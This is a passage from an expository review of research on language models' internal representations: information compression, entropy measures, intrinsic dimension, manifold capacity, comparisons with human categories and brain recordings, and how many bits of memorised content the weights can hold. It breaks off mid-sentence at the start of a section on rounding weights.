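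They also recovered the prompts, using an algorithm that starts from the activations at all positions in one layer. It tries tokens for the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, then moves to the second position. It uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats inverting GPT-2 as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

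A layer can still make information more fragile or harder to use. The recovery algorithm is guaranteed to work only if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Moving activations closer together leaves the information in place but makes it easier for noise to destroy. Most measures of compression in language models measure how close together the activations are.

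### Compression during pretraining

Conklin and colleagues used a coarse measure of this kind to find the two phases in the pretraining of large language models. Sorting every neuron's values into 50 bins would have taken 50 times as much memory, so they instead scaled each activation to length 1, compared it with 100 random directions and used a softmax to turn the similarities into 100 weights. The average of these weights over 10,000 web texts is a probability distribution, and its entropy measures how widely the activations are spread.

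They then repeat the calculation for each token's activations, such as those at the word "bank". If these activations point in similar directions, their entropy is low, and an activation's direction carries a lot of information about its token. The average drop in entropy estimates $I(X;Z)$. Grouping activations by the next token instead gives an estimate of $I(Y;Z)$ in the same way.

In OLMo2 7B, $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Y;Z)$ both rose at first. Once the training loss began to level off, $I(X;Z)$ fell while $I(Y;Z)$ held steady, as the theory predicts. OLMo2 32B also went through both phases, but the 1B model drifted slowly away from the ideal after the first phase. Pythia 6.9B, which trained on less than a tenth as much text as the OLMo2 models, was still expanding late in training. When Conklin and colleagues grouped activations by three or four tokens instead of one, $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Y;Z)$ fell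 together. They suggest that longer stretches of text before and after a given point are so similar in kind that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

Across 47 open models, the ratio of $I(Y;Z)$ to $I(X;Z)$ had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, while $I(Y;Z)$ alone had almost no correlation with it. The ratio did not predict how well a model follows precise instructions, such as keeping to a word count.

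Conklin and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining optimally compresses the training data goes further than their evidence. In any one layer, 100 directions can convey at most $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits, whereas identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 16.6 bits. The method also ignores the length of activations. And because the true optimum would take too much computation to find, they use the line $I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z)$ instead. A representation that depends on the text only through $X$ can't do better than this line. But when $X$ is just the current token, the activation also reflects earlier tokens and may reveal more about the next token than about the current one, so a model near the line isn't necessarily near the optimum. The results do show that, in the larger OLMo2 models, the direction of an activation comes to depend less on the current token while remaining as informative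 about the next.

### Matrix-based entropy

Layers of a finished model may also differ in how much they compress. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compare them using matrix-based entropy, which requires neither bins nor an assumed distribution. Suppose that each of $N$ sentences has one activation vector, and let $K$ be the $N \times N$ table of the inner products between these vectors. An entry is large when two sentences have similar activations. If $K$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ and $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of their sum, then

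$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit $\alpha \to 1$, where this becomes the ordinary entropy of the shares. The effective rank uses the same formula, except that Skean and colleagues don't subtract the average activation first.

The table gives the entropy for three sentences whose activations all have length 1.

| Three sentences | Eigenvalues of $K$ | Entropy |
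|---|---|---|
| Identical activations | 3, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| Every pair has similarity 0.9 | 2.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 bits |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 2, 1, 0 | 0.92 bits |
| All unrelated (perpendicular) | 1, 1, 1 | 1.58 bits |

When every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the entropy is only 0.42 bits, but the three activations are still distinct, so a noiseless reader could always identify the sentence, which takes the full 1.58 bits. In the third row the entropy is higher, but two of the sentences cannot be told apart. Matrix-based entropy therefore measures how evenly activations spread over directions, and a layer with a lower value may well contain more information.

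Skean and colleagues use the formula in two ways. Dataset entropy, the version in the example, takes the average activation for each text and measures how widely a layer separates the texts. Prompt entropy applies the formula to the activations of all the tokens within one text.

"Layer by Layer: Uncovering Hidden Representations in Language Models" tested every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. These tasks represent each text as a single vector, which is used, for example, to classify the text, group it with similar ones or judge how close two sentences are in meaning. The models were Pythia and Llama 3, transformers trained to predict the next token; BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words; and Mamba, which predicts the next token with a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between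 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain somewhat, but chance would not put the peak near the middle so often.

Prompt entropy dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers and then recovered. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. In BERT, entropy stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues found a similar contrast among image models. AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece, had a dip and performed best in its middle layers, while four models with other training objectives kept improving up to the last layer. They conclude that predicting the next piece causes the dip, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Mamba is also trained on next-token prediction and its curve was much flatter.

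They interpret the dip as a bottleneck in which the model filters out noise and retains what matters. But they also took the higher entropy of Qwen 2.5-Math, which has extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, as a sign that it retained more context than the ordinary Qwen 2.5. Either a fall or a rise in entropy can thus count as an improvement. Their theory does not resolve this, because it bounds $I(X;Z)$ by the Shannon entropy $H(Z)$ and treats dataset entropy as analogous to it. $H(Z)$ is the same in every layer of a transformer, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, while matrix-based entropy can rise and fall.

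### One token accounts for the dip

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop in prompt entropy to a single token. In the middle layers of many models, the activation of the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, becomes hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others. Activations like this also caused the single dominant direction that Wang found in Qwen3-0.6B. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue's share is then at least

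$$\frac{M}{M+R}.$$

A text of 100 tokens whose activations are perpendicular and have length 1 has a prompt entropy of $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits. If the first activation grows to a length of 1,000 and the other 99 stay the same, the largest share rises to 99.99% and the entropy falls to about 0.002 bits. By this measure, the layer has compressed almost everything, even though only one activation changed.

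An ablation in Llama 3 8B confirmed that the huge activation causes the drop in entropy. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token, the activation never formed, and the normalised entropy, which usually falls to 0.02, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5. Some other models build up the activation in several stages, and in those the drop disappeared only when the researchers removed every stage. In Llama 3 8B, the ablation also stopped the attention heads from concentrating on the first token. Heads that do so add very little to the residual stream, so in the middle layers the huge activation may limit how much information moves between tokens.

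Low entropy in the middle layers is therefore poor evidence that a model has discarded information there. It also does not explain why those layers do so well on embedding tasks, because intermediate layers also outperform the last layer in BERT and Mamba, where the entropy dip is weak or missing. Researchers could test whether the dip helps at all by removing the huge activation and checking whether the middle layers lose their advantage.

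The advantage depends on the task. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to answer multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model. They also fed intermediate activations directly into the model's output matrix. The resulting next-token predictions kept improving with depth, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed mostly flat until about halfway and then rose. The second method favours late layers because training fits the output matrix to the last layer. Even so, the results suggest that the last layers rearrange information to suit next-token prediction, which makes a text's topic harder for a linear classifier to find.

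### Comparing models with human categories

People also compress information when they use a word like "bird", which covers thousands of species but leaves out their differences. Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes this trade-off between short descriptions and accurate ones. The rate $R$ is the number of bits in a description, the distortion $D$ is its average error, and a good code minimises $R + \lambda D$, where $\lambda$ sets how much errors matter. A JPEG file, for instance, is much smaller than the original image, but its colours are slightly wrong.

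Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, apply this idea to categories. Let $X$ be a set of $N$ words, $C$ a division of them into categories, $e_i$ the model's vector for word $i$, and $\bar e_c$ the average vector of category $c$. A division has the cost

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2.$$

The second term is the distortion, which is small when words in the same category have similar vectors. The first is the number of bits that a word's category reveals about which word it is. If category $c$ has $n_c$ members, it equals

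$$I(X;C) = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c.$$

Encoding eight words by category takes 1 bit with two categories of four words, 3 bits with eight categories of one word, and 0 bits with a single category of eight.

The human data come from three classic studies, two by Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). Together they cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, fruit and birds, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category (an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash). Shani and colleagues compared these data with more than 40 models, including BERT, versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters, and the older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe.

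To test whether models draw the same boundaries as people, the k-means algorithm sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. A score of 0 means the clusters matched the human categories no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Every model did better than chance, averaging about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 for the best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. The strength of the agreement is unclear, however, because the detailed results for input vectors are much lower than the stated average. They range from 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and stay below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B.

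The agreement develops early in training. Across 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. The layer that best matched human categories moved from layer 29 to layer 23. Shani and colleagues take this shift as a sign that the model finds more efficient encodings as it trains, but the shift alone does not show this, since the same processing may have moved to an earlier layer.

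### Are human categories less efficient?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (ICLR 2026) claims that models compress more than people do. With $\beta = 1$, the models' clusters had a lower $\mathcal{L}$ than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues suggest that human concepts trade statistical efficiency for flexibility, and that models lose nuance by being so efficient.

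However, the comparison favours the models. The k-means algorithm searches the model's own vectors for the grouping with the lowest distortion, which is the second term of $\mathcal{L}$. Shani and colleagues then judge the human categories by those same vectors, although people did not form their categories to fit them. Suppose a model places sparrow at 0 on a line, bat at 1, penguin at 4 and cow at 5. K-means groups sparrow with bat and penguin with cow, which takes 1 bit and gives a distortion of 0.25. Dividing the animals into birds and mammals also takes 1 bit, but the distortion is 4. The higher total reflects only the mismatch between this model's vectors and the division into birds and mammals, and does not measure how efficiently people store the four animals.

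A fairer test would place the words according to people's own judgements of similarity and calculate $\mathcal{L}$ for the human categories there. The balance between the two terms also depends on scale, because doubling the length of every vector quadruples the distortion without changing any category. Differences in $\mathcal{L}$ between models are therefore hard to interpret unless the vectors share a common scale. The measure also had no significant correlation, among 13 models, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20, p = 0.51).

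### Word vectors and typicality ratings

Models matched people less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and calculated the rank correlation with human typicality ratings. These are some of the results for input vectors, which the model looks up before any layer processes the text.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
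|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The correlations were usually no better in the layer that best matched the human category boundaries. For BERT-large, they fell to between −0.12 and 0.15. Shani and colleagues conclude that models learn the outlines of categories but miss much of their internal structure.

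Shani and colleagues describe the measure as similarity to the category's name in the text, but as similarity to the centre of a cluster in the captions of the detailed results, so it is unclear which they used. According to the captions, less typical items also have higher human scores. Agreement should then produce negative correlations, so they presumably reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations.

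Even with these details settled, the comparison would put people and models under somewhat different conditions. The people in these studies knew which category they were judging, whereas a word's input vector is the same in every context and has to cover all the word's meanings. The median word in the data has two. The Llama tokenizer also splits the items into 2.2 tokens each on average, and the average of two fragments' vectors may contain little information about the whole word. But splitting can't explain all the differences between models, since BERT and Gemma both average 1.65 tokens per item and BERT still does better in all three studies.

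In later layers, the model's only context is the sentence "This is a robin." The sentence doesn't mention birds, so nothing prompts the model to represent how typical a bird a robin is. A weak correlation shows that typicality is not a major factor in how these vectors are arranged, but the model may still encode which birds are typical. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same instructions Rosch gave her participants and comparing its ratings with theirs. They could also train a linear classifier to predict typicality from the model's activations as it answers.

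## Dimension and separability of activation clouds

The comparison with human categories used a single vector for each word and a single centre for each category. Neuroscientists often study the full range of responses to a category instead. If an animal sees dogs from many angles, every view produces a slightly different pattern of firing. With 1,000 recorded neurons, each pattern is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The points for all the views of dogs form a cloud, and those for cats form another. In the early stages of vision, the two clouds are tangled, because a dog and a cat in the same pose excite many of the same cells. DiCarlo and Cox argued in 2007 that later stages separate the clouds until a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough to distinguish dogs from cats.

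Each word in a language model also forms a cloud, because its activations change with context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about, for example, their category or a typical situation. The words shifted in different ways, and the most common direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in their movement. A single vector would therefore miss most of the effect of context.

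### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where activations lie. A bead on a wire hoop has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle gives its position. The hoop's variance is spread equally over two directions, so its effective rank is 2. Bending the wire into a tangle that fills a room raises the effective rank to about 3, but the intrinsic dimension is still 1.

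A common estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second-nearest neighbour, $r_2$. Suppose that the points are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball whose radius is $t$ times smaller has only $1/t^d$ of the volume, so the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ satisfies

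$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d}.$$

In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. In ten dimensions, half of the ratios are below 1.07. The natural logarithm of $\mu$ has an average of $1/d$, which gives the estimate for $n$ points:

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \ln \mu_i}.$$

For four points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, the logarithms add up to 1.38, so the estimate is 4/1.38, or 2.9. Real estimates use thousands of points. GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN, compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, which makes it less sensitive to noise. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models tested.

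### What the estimates depend on

Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend heavily on which words are in the sample. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, first compared more than 2,600 different nouns with about 43 prepositions in Qwen3-8B. The nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer. When they used 25 of each, with 400 occurrences per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

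The estimate depends on which neighbours GRIDE compares. Suppose a sample of 10,000 activations contains 100 nouns with 100 occurrences each. Every activation then has 99 others from the same noun, and in early and middle layers these are nearly always its closest neighbours. Comparing the 32nd and 64th neighbours therefore measures how one noun varies with context. The 128th and 256th neighbours belong to other nouns, so comparing them measures how nouns differ from one another. The first comparison of nouns and prepositions mixed these two kinds of variation, because each noun occurred only about four times and each preposition hundreds of times.

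Osman and colleagues varied the number of nouns from 1 to 10,000 and found the switch where this argument predicts it. It begins when the farther neighbour's rank reaches the number of occurrences per noun and ends at twice that rank. Samples with fewer nouns gave higher estimates before the switch, and samples with more nouns gave higher estimates after it. The pattern held across six scales and eight models. Comparing the layers of one model on the same texts avoids most of the problem. But in the last layers, the share of neighbours from the same noun fell to between 20% and 40% in the most varied samples, so the estimator may measure different things at different depths.

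Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise the more basic objection that the true intrinsic dimension can never rise from one layer to the next. A layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and stretching and folding a thread leaves it one-dimensional. Yet the estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The true dimension is in fact zero in every layer, because prompts are discrete and separate points have no extent in any direction. The estimators are also known to give values that are far too low when the true dimension is high. The rise in the early layers rules out an underestimate by the same factor in every layer, which would have kept comparisons between layers valid.

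The theorem, however, concerns infinitely small neighbourhoods, while the estimators measure dimension at the scale of the gaps between neighbouring samples. A ribbon that is a metre long and a millimetre wide looks like a line when the samples are a centimetre apart. If a layer stretches it to a metre wide, the estimate rises from 1 to 2, although the ribbon always had two dimensions. A rise in the estimate can therefore reflect a real change in the cloud even if its true dimension stays the same. Similarly, the exact value of mutual information is the same in every layer, but coarse measures of it change.

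Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the change is in how evenly variance is spread over directions. In their three language models, the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenspectrum, and both rose in early layers and fell in later ones. (This entropy compares the last tokens of 10,000 texts, whereas the entropy that drops in the middle layers because of the first token compares the tokens of one text.) The two measures can still diverge. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which intrinsic dimension tracked how meanings combine, while linear dimension tracked more superficial properties of the text.

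### Dimension as a predictor of brain signals

Intrinsic dimension also indicates which layers best predict activity in the human brain. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) used two sets of recordings of people listening to stories. In the first, an fMRI scanner tracked blood flow in the brains of three people, who each heard about 20 hours of podcasts. In the second, electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded electrical activity (ECoG) in nine people as they heard a 30-minute podcast.

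They gave the same stories to six language models and three speech models. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict the brain signal from the activations, and scored the layer by the correlation between predicted and measured signals on held-out data. They measured intrinsic dimension separately, on 10,000 short extracts from ordinary training text or, for the speech models, from audiobooks. For some of the models, the table gives the rank correlation between dimension and score across layers.

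| Model | Type | fMRI | ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | language | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| OPT-13B | language | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-160M | language | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | language | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| WavLM-base-plus | speech | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| Whisper-large | speech | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| All nine models together | both | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The layer with the highest dimension was usually within a few layers of the one that best predicted fMRI responses. In OPT-13B, for instance, dimension peaked at layer 25 of 40 and fMRI prediction at layer 29. Halving or doubling the scale of the estimator changed most of the strong correlations by less than 0.1. The correlations for single models are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because any two quantities that peak in the middle layers will correlate strongly. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*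 (2026), which used image captions to predict responses to pictures, found that prediction was best just after the high-dimensional layers.

Layers between 40% and 70% of the way through a model predicted brain activity best, but the last layer is the best at predicting the next word. This doesn't fit well with some neuroscientists' view that models resemble the brain because both learn by predicting what comes next. Cheng and colleagues also used a regression to compare how a layer's dimension and its next-word error relate to its brain-prediction score. For fMRI, a layer whose dimension was one standard deviation higher had a score 0.63 standard deviations higher, and next-word error had almost no effect. For ECoG, both mattered, but the effect of dimension was about four times as large.

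The link between dimension and brain prediction develops during training. In eight checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG across layers and checkpoints. Much of that correlation could arise because both grow as a model improves. The layer with the highest dimension also changed during training and settled at layer 13, next to the layers that best predict the brain, which is better evidence for the link. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so it cannot be the only reason for the match.

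### Does higher dimension cause the match?

Cheng and colleagues then trained WavLM-base-plus, up to its ninth layer, to predict the fMRI signals directly. For all three listeners, its predictions improved, its activations contained more information about meaning, and its intrinsic dimension rose. The experiment shows that training on brain data can raise the dimension, but not that a higher dimension improves the predictions. It also tested only WavLM, a speech model, which had the weakest link between dimension and brain prediction.

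A control experiment suggests that the dimension need not rise. When the researchers trained the same layer to match Llama-3-8B's activations for the same stories, brain prediction and information about meaning again increased, but the dimension did not.

Cheng and colleagues also raised the dimension without adding any knowledge of language, by giving each word a random vector and expanding it into more and more random features. Predictions of brain activity improved slightly, then levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 once the dimension passed 150. The best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language, some of which help to predict brain activity.

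The brain may compute even those features differently. The model and the listener receive the same story, so when it moves from a hospital to a beach, both the activations and the brain signals change. A regression can then link the two even if the model and the brain process language differently. Antonello and Huth argued in 2022 that the match is a side effect of general-purpose features, and Schönmann and colleagues argued in 2025 that dependencies within natural speech can explain results that others had attributed to prediction. The random features don't settle this, because they lack both information about the story's content and any shared way of processing it. A stricter test would use only sentences about the same topic, so that changes in topic couldn't produce a match.

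### Manifold capacity

The dimension of a cloud does not determine how easily a boundary can separate it from another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that a boundary within 2 to 8 dimensions could separate correct answers from incorrect ones, while the activations as a whole had an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12. Manifold capacity measures this separability directly. If $P$ clouds in $N$ dimensions are each labelled plus or minus at random, a flat boundary sorts them when all the plus clouds lie on one side and all the minus clouds on the other. The capacity is the number of clouds per dimension, $P/N$, at which such a boundary exists for half of all labellings.

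If every cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2. Cover proved in 1965 that, for $P$ points in $N$ dimensions, a separating boundary through the origin exists with the same probability as getting at most $N-1$ heads in $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $P = 2N$, there are $2N-1$ tosses, and the chance of at most $N-1$ heads is exactly one half. In high dimensions, the probability falls sharply around $P = 2N$. In 100 dimensions, a boundary exists for almost every labelling of 150 points, but for fewer than one in 1,000 labellings of 250 points.

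Larger clouds are harder to sort. As an extreme case, suppose that every cloud is an endless straight line. The boundary must run parallel to all $P$ lines, which uses up $P$ dimensions. In the remaining $N-P$ dimensions, each line looks like a point, and the boundary can sort $2(N-P)$ points. Setting $P = 2(N-P)$ gives a capacity of 2/3. If each cloud extends endlessly in $D$ directions, the same argument gives

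$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{2D+1},$$

which is about 0.1 for ten directions.

Real clouds have a limited radius $R$, measured here relative to the distance from the origin to the cloud's centre. The boundary must then pass each centre with some room to spare, and the room needed grows with $\kappa = R\sqrt{D}$. For small clouds with many dimensions and random orientations, the theory that Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky published in 2018 gives approximately

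$$\frac{N}{P} = (1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa) + \kappa\,\varphi(\kappa),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. With a radius of 0.1, the capacity falls from 2 for points to 0.96 for clouds of 25 dimensions, 0.52 for 100 and 0.20 for 400. Doubling the radius lowers it as much as quadrupling the dimension.

In practice, researchers project the activations onto fewer and fewer random directions until a flat boundary usually fails to separate the clouds, then divide the number of clouds by the number of directions remaining. They often use meaningful labels instead of random ones, so the results are useful for comparing layers or prompts but can't be compared with the limit of 2.

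### Separability during a worked answer

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Chun, Polo and Chung measured capacity while models worked through problems step by step. The 256 problems were nested logical expressions, like "(True and False) or (True xor True)" but with 31 operations each. The main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, solved the operations in a fixed order and wrote down each result. It answered 99.2% of the problems correctly this way, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately. Guessing would give 50%.

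At a given point in the answers, the 256 activations form two clouds for each operation, one for problems where the operation's result is true and one for problems where it is false. In layer 20, the capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell almost to the baseline. It rose again, less steeply, when a later operation needed that result. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern, although gpt-oss-20b solved only 78% of the problems. Ministral also showed this pattern on a second task, where it checked a written description of an applicant against a set of criteria.

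To test whether the second rise occurred only because the model was about to write the earlier result again, Chun and colleagues had it write asterisks in place of the values it was combining. Capacity still rose, which suggests that the rise is connected with the calculation itself.

Linear classifiers trained on the activations, known as probes, stayed above 90% accuracy while the model solved the next two operations, even though the capacity had already fallen. Probe accuracy can overstate how well the activations represent a result, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, some flat boundary fits 256 points under almost any labels. Probes have also scored well on meaningless control tasks, even with held-out examples. Chun and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a result stays in the residual stream but is "ready" for use only when the capacity is high. They think the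 model clears its workspace this way to make room for the next step.

The model may not need high capacity, though. If an answer lies along one direction with little variance, random projections mix it with much stronger variation, so the capacity is low, but a trained probe can still find it. The later layers are also trained and could read the same direction. This is a realistic possibility because models in the SciQ experiments depended on their weak directions. It is also unclear whether the model is short of room, since both estimates of the dimension stayed near ten throughout the answer. Attention heads can also fetch earlier results from the tokens where the model wrote them. To show that readiness matters, researchers would have to lower the capacity at the critical moment and check whether the model then makes mistakes.

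### Separable clouds the model fails to use

High capacity doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B classify sentences. The main test set had 500 sentences, written by another language model, that expressed joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. One type of prompt listed the five categories, and another gave 1 to 40 worked examples.

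In Llama 3.1 8B, the list led to better accuracy than five or fewer examples, but the examples produced higher capacity at the last token, where the model gives its answer. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples were in the prompt. Capacity hardly changed, and even in the worst runs it was well above the capacity with the list. The clouds for the five emotions were easy to separate, but the output matrix did not use this separability.

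Random guessing among five categories would be right 20% of the time, so the worst runs did worse than chance. The scoring may be part of the reason, because an answer counted as wrong if the model's top choice was outside the list. A reply of "happiness" instead of "joy" would fail even if the model had recognised the emotion.

Another test swapped the labels consistently, for example by using "Anger" for joyful sentences. Accuracy was low whether answers were scored against the swapped labels or the original ones, but the capacity was about the same as with the correct labels. The examples had evidently organised the activations by emotion without teaching the model which word to produce.

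Worked examples also affected information that the task did not require. The researchers labelled the same sentences by topic and by intent, such as sarcastic or literal. In the early and middle layers, examples of one task made the categories of the other tasks easier to separate. In the late layers, however, more examples lowered the capacity for the other tasks at the last token. A probe for topic could therefore succeed in a middle layer even when the model is classifying emotions and never uses the topic.

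## How many bits the weights hold and how much rounding they survive

A model's activations change with every text, but its weights stay the same after training, so whatever the model has learned must be in the weights. Cover showed that a flat boundary, which has one adjustable weight per dimension, can store about two random labels, or 2 bits, per weight. No such formula exists for a transformer, but researchers can measure its capacity by experiment.

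Developers routinely round a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory, a process called quantization. The rounded model often works almost as well as the original. One explanation is that the weights have more bits than the model needs.

### Memorising random strings

Ordinary text is a poor test of a model's capacity because the model can predict much of it from general rules. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-type models on random strings, which have no rules to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a string takes 704 bits.

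A trained model can shorten a string it has seen. If it gives the string a probability $p$, a standard compression method can write the string in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For example, a model that gives every token in a string a probability of 1/2 reduces the string to 64 bits, so it must have memorised the other 640. For $N$ strings, the total is

$$704\,N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2\frac{1}{p(x_i)}.$$

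Morris and colleagues trained each model on datasets of many sizes. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits stored rose until it reached a plateau, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters (weights) levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings.

Across 16 model shapes with 16-bit weights, measured capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. A line fitted to capacity against model size gave 3.64, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of about 3.6. Doubling the weight precision to 32 bits raised the average by only 9%, to 3.83. All these values are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

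The measured models had at most about 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues checked the capacity figure indirectly on larger models by using it to predict how well someone could tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. A score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 at three dataset sizes and observed 54.6, 71.1 and 95.9. For a model with 124 million parameters, the middle prediction was 9 points too high.

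The number of bits per parameter also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels instead of random strings and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied the approach to adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model, and found up to 2 bits per adapter parameter. This is again a lower bound.

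### Facts instead of strings

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) made an earlier estimate by counting facts about up to 20 million invented people, each given a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Excluding the name, the facts about one person amount to 47.6 bits. The training text expressed each fact in many different sentences, but only the names and facts counted towards the total.

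When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow, and even for models without MLP blocks. With 100 appearances per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter.

The two experiments measure different abilities. A model can memorise a random string without being able to use any of it elsewhere, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to connect a fact with a name across different wordings. To check that the facts were usable, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models could use most of the stored facts, although those at the limit of their capacity answered less accurately than their stored bits suggested. Training time may also contribute to the gap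 between the two experiments, since each random string in a dataset of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they know, treats 3.6 bits per parameter as a refinement of the earlier figure of 2. But 2 bits seems the better starting point for estimating size, because it refers to facts that a model can retrieve. The table applies both figures to a model with one billion parameters, which occupies 2 GB with 16-bit weights.

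| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 450 MB | 5.1 million strings of 64 tokens |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 MB | 40 million biographies |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 125 MB | 20 million biographies |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 88 MB | 14 million biographies |

Either figure is small compared with the training text. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold one bit for every 520 training tokens, so it can't have stored most of its training text word for word. On real text, Morris and colleagues' models began to improve on unseen examples only once the dataset contained more bits than the models could memorise.

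### The size of the rounding error

Rounding acts like noise in the weights. A common method divides them into groups of 128 and spaces the permitted values, or levels, evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ levels, so the gap between neighbours is

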